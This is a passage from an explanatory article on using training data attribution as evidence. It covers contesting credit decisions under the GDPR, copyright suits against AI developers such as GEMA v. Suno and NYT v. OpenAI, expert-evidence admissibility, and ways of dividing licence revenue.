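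The lists were more informative when the bias was concentrated in one group. Yang, Xu and Yu gave each borrower an arbitrary tag, X or Y, then falsely labeled 90% of the creditworthy X borrowers as defaulters. When the model misjudged people with tag X, 60% of the records listed for them came from the falsified group, compared with 23% for people with tag Y. A bank could use such lists to find a suspicious batch of records, then check all of it.

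Several different sets of training records may also flip the same decision, and the set can depend on the random seed, as Yang, Jain and Wallace acknowledge. An applicant and a bank could each produce a valid set and draw opposite conclusions. A large set may support the bank, since Su and colleagues note that it can indicate a robust prediction. A reviewer should therefore ask whether the decision changes when the bank corrects every error it can find, rather than how few records it takes to change it.

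### Who could run the challenge

A refused applicant can start such a challenge but usually can't carry it out. Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who understands the law and the statistics. That would help when the facts about the applicant are wrong, but a case worker without access to the training file couldn't find a default wrongly entered in someone else's record.

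The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas (2017) recognised a similar problem in Houston, where the school district used scores from the software company SAS to decide which teachers to dismiss. Each score depended on the test results of other teachers' students as well as the teacher's own. The court observed that "the accuracy of one score hinges upon the accuracy of all", so teachers couldn't check their own scores without the data behind everyone's. Even their expert, who had seen far more of the computer code than a teacher could, could not reproduce the scores. The court refused to dismiss the teachers' claim that this denied them due process.

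The ruling is the closest a court has come to saying that people may need other people's records to contest a decision about themselves. But it wasn't a final judgment, and it didn't involve attribution. It also relied on a constitutional duty that binds public bodies, so it wouldn't help someone refused by a private bank.

The human reviewer whom Article 22(3) requires is the obvious person to run the first check, because the bank has the model and often the training file. The reviewer needs authority to order retraining and overrule the score. But the bank would then be investigating its own mistake. Freiesleben and colleagues leave open who should provide the evidence and who should mediate when the two sides' interests conflict.

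A data protection authority can compare many complaints, so it is better placed to discover that one supplier's false default records affected hundreds of people. It is unlikely to investigate a single refused loan. A court-appointed expert could do so if the dispute reaches court, and could use the same test protocol as an auditor.

A sensible arrangement would let the applicant trigger the bank's check with modest evidence, such as an unexplained change between two scores or signs that the model had learned from very few similar borrowers. An authority or court expert would be involved only if the bank refused to check or the applicant disputed the result.

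### What the bank should do if the challenge succeeds

Correcting a false training record changes the applicant's score only after the bank retrains the model and rescores the application. The bank should also rescore the other people whom the faulty model refused. But retraining can also change scores that nobody has disputed. Houston's school district gave this effect and the cost as reasons for not recalculating a teacher's score.

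The applicant shouldn't have to wait for a new model. A person at the bank can make a fresh decision straight away, without the disputed score, using the applicant's corrected data and any new evidence. This is also the best remedy for predictive multiplicity, where there is no bad record to correct. The bank may still refuse the loan, since Article 22(3) only guarantees a chance to contest the decision.

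If the bank won't act, a data protection authority can order it to correct or erase false personal data and to make its processing comply with the GDPR. Such an order might require retraining, although the GDPR doesn't mention it. The Texas court went further and wrote that when a public agency's secret algorithm makes due process impossible, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy and keep the trade secrets protected.

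## Using attribution as evidence in copyright disputes

A novelist who suspects an AI company of copying a book has to prove infringement, and a court or a settlement then has to set the payment. The company owes the novelist no explanation under the GDPR, Article 86 of the AI Act or credit law because, unlike a lender that refuses a loan, it has made no decision about the novelist.

### Five things a claimant may need to prove

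A claim against the developer of a generative model can raise five questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Most useful evidence | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Was the work in the training data? | The developer's data, or a membership test | Doesn't connect the work to any output |
| Does the model store the work? | Extraction, meaning prompts that get the model to reproduce it | A failed attempt doesn't prove that the work isn't there |
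| Does an output copy the work? | A comparison of the two | The match may have another source |
| Did the output derive from the work? | A search of the training data for other sources, then attribution | Needs the developer's data and a lot of computation |
| How much does the developer owe? | Licence fees, sales and revenue, and possibly attribution | No accepted way to turn influence into money |

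Searching the training data is the simplest way to find out whether it included a work. US courts can order a developer to allow this before trial, and lawyers for the New York Times have searched OpenAI's training data on computers that OpenAI set up for them. German procedure has no equivalent, according to *GEMA v. Suno* (2026), a summary of a case about AI music by the law firm SKW Schwarz.

A claimant without access to the training data can run a membership test, which checks whether the model predicts a text better than it predicts similar texts from outside that data. Suppose the test flags 60% of the articles a developer used and 5% of those the developer didn't use. A publisher runs it on 10,000 articles, of which the developer used 1,000. The test flags 600 used articles and 450 unused ones, so only about 57% of the flagged articles were used. *Technological Aspects of Generative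 AI in the Context of Copyright* (Brando, 2025), a study for the European Parliament, adds that these tests can't measure how much a work influenced the model.

Extraction gives stronger evidence when it works. If the model gives each of the next 50 words of a poem a 98% chance, it will produce the whole passage about 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). At 90% per word, this falls to 0.5%, and a claimant who tried only 20 times would probably never get the full passage. Some developers let users see the probability of each word, so an expert can calculate the chance of the whole passage without generating thousands of answers.

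If an output matches the work, the developer may say that the output came from another source. A search of the training data can find other possible sources. OLMoTrace, a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, finds word-for-word matches between a model's answer and trillions of words of open training data within seconds. Attribution becomes useful when the search returns several possible sources and the parties disagree about which ones influenced the output.

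### Why influence is not copying

Suppose a local newspaper was the only source to report that a bridge would close on 4 March, and a chatbot trained on the article gives a user the date without copying the article's wording. The model assigns the right date a probability of 70% if the article is in its training data and 2% if it isn't. The article has a large influence on the answer, but the newspaper has no copyright claim over that answer, because copyright protects the article's wording and not the fact.

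Conversely, a model's output can copy a famous song even though the influence of the songwriter's own page is close to zero. LG München I (2025), a regional court in Munich, noted in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* that a language model may reproduce a text because it appeared on many websites in the training data. Suppose a chorus appears on 300 pages, including the songwriter's, and the model reproduces it 95% of the time on request. Without the songwriter's page, the model might still reproduce it 94.9% of the time, but without any of the 300 pages, it would almost never do so.

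Copyright protects the song whichever page the developer took it from, so an expert should treat all 300 copies as one group. How an attribution method ranks the individual pages doesn't matter to the songwriter's claim.

Influence functions can also understate the effect of memorised works. The estimate for a training record is proportional to the slope of the model's loss on that record. If the model has memorised a poem, it predicts the poem almost perfectly, so both the loss and the slope are close to zero. Deng and colleagues report the criticism that influence functions rank confidently predicted training records as uninfluential. Yet retraining without the poem could show a very large effect. An expert who used only this estimate might testify that the poem hardly affected an output that reproduces it word for word.

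### How claimants have proved copying so far

The most detailed European rulings come from Munich, where GEMA, the society that collects royalties for German composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics that had been in its models' training data. GEMA's lawyers asked ChatGPT simple questions, such as what the words of a song were, without letting it search the web. They put some of the questions to custom versions of the chatbot that they had told to act as an expert on lyrics. The answers did not match the originals exactly, but the court, LG München I, compared the two and concluded in November 2025 that the models had memorised the lyrics.

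PwC's *LG München* explains that the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were long and complex. The court didn't require GEMA to find where in the model a song was stored, since it was enough that the parameters contained the song and someone could make it perceptible again. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, because the prompts were too simple to have provoked them. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) reported in August that the ruling was under appeal.

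GEMA won most of a second case in the same court on 31 July 2026, against the music generator Suno. The judgment, which isn't final, concerned the melodies, harmonies, rhythms and arrangements of six songs. JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA-protected music* reports that Suno's training on the songs was undisputed. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered the original lyrics, a title and a style, but no musical instructions. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, they needed 176 identical prompts to get the disputed version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", 124 for "Big in Japan", and between 4 and 14 for each of the other four songs.

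Suno's lawyers could reasonably object to the number of attempts. If an unrelated output had a 1 in 1,000 chance of resembling a song closely enough, 176 attempts would produce at least one match 16% of the time. The true chance is probably much lower for a whole melody with its harmony, but it might not be for a short phrase. A claimant can answer this objection by running the same number of prompts for songs that were not in the training data and reporting the number of matches.

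In England, Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in the UK. Its remaining copyright claim, as the law firm Herzog (2025) explains, treated importing the trained model as a secondary infringement. The High Court rejected that claim in November 2025, finding that the model's parameters don't store copies of the training images. In December 2025 the court gave Getty permission to appeal.

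Getty won part of its trade mark claim because early versions of the model had produced pictures with distorted Getty or iStock watermarks. A watermark is a crude but persuasive form of attribution. It indicates that Getty's pictures as a group affected the output, but not which ones.

Two US courts ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the authors didn't claim that the model's answers copied their books. Anthropic still faced a trial over pirated copies it had downloaded and kept, and it agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion. SKW Schwarz reports that a court approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, and that it covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each. The key evidence was the list of files Anthropic had downloaded, so nobody had to examine the model.

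In *Kadrey v. Meta*, prompts designed to extract text from Meta's Llama models produced no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books. The judge ruled for Meta on training but left open a separate claim that Meta had distributed books while downloading them. The judge also suggested that authors in another case might win by showing that a model floods the market with competing works. Evidence that books influenced a model could matter for that argument even if the model doesn't copy their text. For example, an expert might retrain a small model without any romance novels and measure how much worse it is at writing them.

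Meta offered the closest thing to attribution in these cases. It told the court that, in its expert's tests, a single book changed the model's performance on standard benchmarks by less than 0.06%, which was no more than noise. These tests measured the model's general ability, so they don't trace any output to a book. They also have the same flaw as removing one of 300 copies of a song, because a collection can be valuable even when each book adds almost nothing on its own.

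*New York Times v. OpenAI*, which began in December 2023, depends more on the model's outputs. The newspaper's complaint included 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles, usually after a prompt containing the opening lines. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had needed tens of thousands of attempts to produce them. In January 2026 the judge upheld an order that OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. Unlike prompts written by lawyers, those records can help show how often ordinary users receive copied text.

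No party in any of these cases appears to have used influence estimates to trace a disputed output to particular training records. The claimants didn't need to where the outputs were close copies, and influence alone would not have proved infringement in the other cases.

### When the output comes from the live web

Training data attribution cannot identify the source when a chatbot copies an article it has just retrieved. TechnoLlama's *An end to the input-output dichotomy in AI copyright* points out that many answers now draw on an online search, so they may have no connection with the training data.

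This problem arose in *Like Company v. Google*, the first case about generative AI to reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian publisher complained that Google's chatbot had reproduced its news articles, and a court in Budapest asked the Court of Justice about both the chatbot's training and its answers. Wolters Kluwer's *Do AI models dream of dolphins in lake Balaton?* called the connection between the questions about training and the facts of the case "spurious at best".

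Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, largely agreed. The Advocate General, who gives the Court independent advice, wrote on 3 November that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained its models on these articles. Szpunar therefore considered the training questions hypothetical, but added a provisional view that EU law generally permits such training under its text and data mining exception. Szpunar advised the Court to concentrate on the chatbot's answers, because the chatbot had presumably used the articles in them.

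*Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release on Advocate General Szpunar's opinion, sets out two factors that decide whether a chatbot's answer infringes the publisher's reproduction right. The first is whether the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for instance by evading a paywall. The second is whether the answer only relates facts or recognisably reuses the article's form of expression, so that the user no longer needs to read the original. The opinion does not bind the Court, which had not yet ruled when Szpunar gave it.

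When a chatbot may have taken an answer from the web, the best evidence of the source is its log of the pages it retrieved. An expert should rule out retrieval before attributing any output to training, as GEMA's lawyers did by excluding web search. Otherwise, an attribution method could return a plausible list of old articles for an answer that the chatbot copied from a page published that morning.

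### Whether a court would admit an attribution

Federal courts in the US apply Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party that calls an expert has to show that the testimony will more likely than not help to settle a disputed fact, rests on enough data, and applies reliable methods in a reliable way. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court listed factors for judging a method:

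- whether anyone can test it, and has
- whether other experts have reviewed it
- how often it is wrong
- whether standards control its use
- whether the relevant field accepts it

The strength of attribution evidence depends on the expert's method. Suppose a music generator produces a song with a 12-note phrase from a 1998 ballad. The developer finds a similar phrase in 40 old folk recordings in the training data and says the model learned the phrase from them. If that is true, the output didn't copy the ballad. The claimant's expert trains a smaller version of the model five times with the ballad and five times without it, then generates 10,000 songs from each version using the same prompts. On average, the phrase appears in 60 songs when the ballad was in the data and in 8 when it wasn't. Leaving out the folk recordings instead lowers the average only from 60 to 55.

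This is good evidence that the phrase came from the ballad. Another expert can repeat the experiment, and the five runs show how much of the difference could be chance. The expert can also estimate an error rate by running the same test with ballads unrelated to the phrase. If leaving out one of those often produces a similar drop, the original result is weak evidence.

The developer's best objection would be that the expert tested a different model. A commercial model may have learned from far more data, and models of different sizes can depend on different training records. The expert could partly address this by testing several sizes and checking whether the effect persists, but only the developer could run the experiment on the real model. A court might order the developer to do so, though the cost would weigh against such an order for a very large model.

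A ranked list from an influence function would be much easier to exclude. The method has a large research literature, but no professional body has set standards for using it in court, and researchers have tested its accuracy mainly on small models. The opposing lawyer could quote Brando, who describes influence functions as a proof of concept that isn't mature enough for large models. Even an accurate list could fail the requirement to help the court if the dispute is about whether the output copies protected expression.

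A rule proposed in the US in 2025 would apply the standards of Rule 702 to machine output that a party offers without an expert. A claimant who submitted only a list from an attribution service would then face the same questions about reliability.

German judges weigh all the evidence freely under section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure, with no equivalent of the *Daubert* hearing. They treat an expert report from one party as part of that party's argument, and the court can appoint its own expert if it lacks the knowledge to decide. In the Suno case, the judges evaluated the reports from both sides but refused to appoint an expert because they considered themselves listeners familiar with music. PPC Land reports that they compared bass figures and upbeats in the outputs with those in the originals.

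Judges can hear whether two pieces of music resemble each other, but not whether one influenced the other. If a German case depended on whether a musical phrase came from a ballad or a folk tune, the court would probably need an expert and the developer's cooperation. In England, a party needs the court's permission to use expert evidence, and the court allows only what it reasonably requires. This rule favours a narrow question about one disputed phrase over a general study of what influenced a model.

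### What developers must disclose

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Providers use the European Commission's template to name large datasets and describe the rest. They must also list the top 10% of the web domains they collected material from, ranked by amount of content, or fewer if they are small companies.

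A newspaper can often learn from the summary that a developer collected pages from its website. A novelist may find the name of a dataset known to contain pirated books. But the summary doesn't list individual works, and a songwriter whose lyrics appeared on a few small websites may find nothing. The summary mainly helps claimants decide whom to sue and what to ask for.

More detailed tracing is difficult because a finished model contains no record of which works shaped its parameters. Brando concludes that current models provide no reliable way to trace or measure a work's influence on an output, and that this makes it harder for rights holders to prove their claims.

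MAGIC's accuracy weakens Brando's conclusion slightly, but MAGIC was tested on small or fine-tuned models, and a claimant outside the company can't repeat the training. The conclusion still holds in practice for the large commercial models that people sue over. Brando also thinks the problem is solvable in principle and wants developers to invest in solving it.

The study is less convincing when it suggests that the law should look beyond copying to "functional dependence" on training data. Every output depends to some degree on every work that shaped the parameters. If dependence were enough for infringement, each chatbot answer would infringe millions of works, including works it does not resemble. Dependence makes more sense as a basis for sharing money than for deciding who infringed.

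Some lawmakers would instead shift the burden of proof to developers. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, proposed in a 2025 draft report that the law presume a developer used a work if the developer hadn't met its transparency duties. A bill introduced in the French Senate in December 2025 would presume use whenever an indication from the system's development, deployment or output makes use plausible. The developer could rebut that presumption with contrary evidence.

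Under such a rule, a rough attribution or a membership test might be enough to raise the presumption, even if neither could prove the claim alone. A developer with good records could respond by searching its data, but one without them would have difficulty, so the rule would give developers a reason to keep records. But the presumption would cover only whether the developer used the work. The claimant would still have to show that the use was unlawful, and that any disputed output copied protected expression.

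### Images and music

Researchers have not even agreed on what to attribute for image generators. These models, called diffusion models, start from random noise and remove it step by step. Deng and colleagues list three quantities that researchers have attributed, including the model's training loss and its prediction of the noise at each step. None of these directly measures what a court would look at, such as the composition of a photograph or the design of a character.

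The best-known figures on memorisation come from a 2023 paper by Nicholas Carlini and co-authors. They generated 500 pictures from the caption of each of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data, and identified 109 near-copies of training images, or about 3 for every 10,000 captions. The model had therefore stored some images well enough to reproduce them. But these were the images most likely to be memorised, so a photographer picked at random would almost certainly have no near-copy to use as evidence.

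These figures also help reconcile the apparently conflicting rulings of the London and Munich courts on whether a model contains the works it was trained on. The same model can contain some of those works and not others, so a claimant should prove storage separately for each work. The Suno judgment, as quoted by PPC Land, makes the related point that "not all models memorize their training data".

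The number of prompts needed to get a song from a model is a rough measure of how readily the model reproduces it. Suno's model produced a close version of one song after 4 attempts and of another only after 176. The Munich court considered even the lower rate harmful to the market, because Suno had 2.21 million visitors in one month of 2024. But it also held that a song that takes up to 176 attempts to get isn't available at a time of the user's choosing, so one of GEMA's claims failed.

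Researchers have tried two main ways of tracing generated music back to its sources. One group searched the 5 million clips used to train a generator called VampNet for music that sounded like its outputs, and checked the results with human listeners. Like the search for similar fashion pictures by Aivalis and colleagues, this may miss influential recordings that sound different. The other method, from a 2025 paper that Brando cites, makes the model unlearn an output and then looks for the training tracks it has become worse at predicting. This avoids retraining the model once for each track, but the result is still an estimate, and an expert would have to check it against retraining on a smaller model.

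### Dividing revenue

Courts and settlements have so far set payments without measuring influence. Authors in the Anthropic settlement receive about the same amount for each book, regardless of how much the book influenced the model. The Munich court ordered Suno to disclose its revenue from the infringements, but JUVE Patent reports that the amount of damages is still undecided. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA wants separate licence fees for training, for outputs and for what users do with the outputs.

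In a US copyright case, attribution could be used as evidence of how much of the infringer's profits the copyright owner can recover as damages. The owner must prove only the infringer's gross revenue. The infringer must then prove its costs and which part of the profit came from something other than the work. A developer might use attribution to argue that one song contributed almost nothing. The owner could reply by measuring the combined effect of all copies and versions of the song.

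Attribution is better suited to licensing than to litigation. A lawsuit usually concerns one output, so an error can decide the case. A licence may cover millions of outputs, and random errors in the individual estimates will largely cancel out over a year. Systematic errors won't cancel out, so if the method underrates memorised works, for example, the same songwriters will be paid too little every month.

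Brando suggests paying rights holders from a common pool according to how much of their work is in the dataset, or weighting payments by estimated influence. A pool is simple and easy to audit, but it rewards quantity. Weighting by influence seems fairer, except when two works can substitute for each other.

Suppose a music service earns €100 from songs in a style that its model could have learned from either of two similar recordings, A and B, which belong to different labels. Removing A changes nothing because B is still there, and removing B changes nothing either. Payment by influence gives both labels zero. Data Shapley avoids this by averaging what each recording adds over every order in which the developer could have added them:

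| Order | Value added by A | Value added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | €100 | €0 |
| B, then A | €0 | €100 |
| Average | €50 | €50 |

The owner of A can exploit this seemingly fair split by submitting the same recording twice. There are then three interchangeable recordings, each worth €33.33, and the owner of A collects €66.67. A scheme that pays by influence therefore has to detect duplicates and treat them as one work before it calculates anything. The contract should specify whether a cover version or a slightly different mix counts as a duplicate.

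Several companies already sell attribution for this purpose. In September 2025 the Swedish music rights society STIM launched a licence for AI companies that relies on technology from the start-up Sureel to trace generated music to the works that influenced it. ProRata, which runs an AI search service, promises to share half of its revenue with publishers according to how much each contributed to an answer. Tracing a song to the recordings that shaped a model's parameters is much harder than ProRata's task, because ProRata's service retrieves licensed articles to write each answer and can record which ones it used.

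There are few independent tests of these commercial systems, and tests of published methods on open models give little support for percentages as precise as "12% Artist A and 7% Artist B" for a generated song. In the fact-tracing tests by Sindlinger and colleagues, even the best method's top ten results were mostly sentences that had not taught the model the fact.

Before a rights society signs with an attribution vendor, it can ask for a test. It could give the vendor a catalogue of 1,000 songs, have the developer train small models with and without random groups of them, and check whether the vendor's percentages predict the differences between the models. The test should include songs that were never in the training data, to see how much money would go to people who contributed nothing, and the society should compare the results with a plain similarity search. If the percentages predict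 the effect of whole catalogues but not of single songs, the society could use attribution to divide the money between labels and let each label pay its artists by another rule, such as streams.
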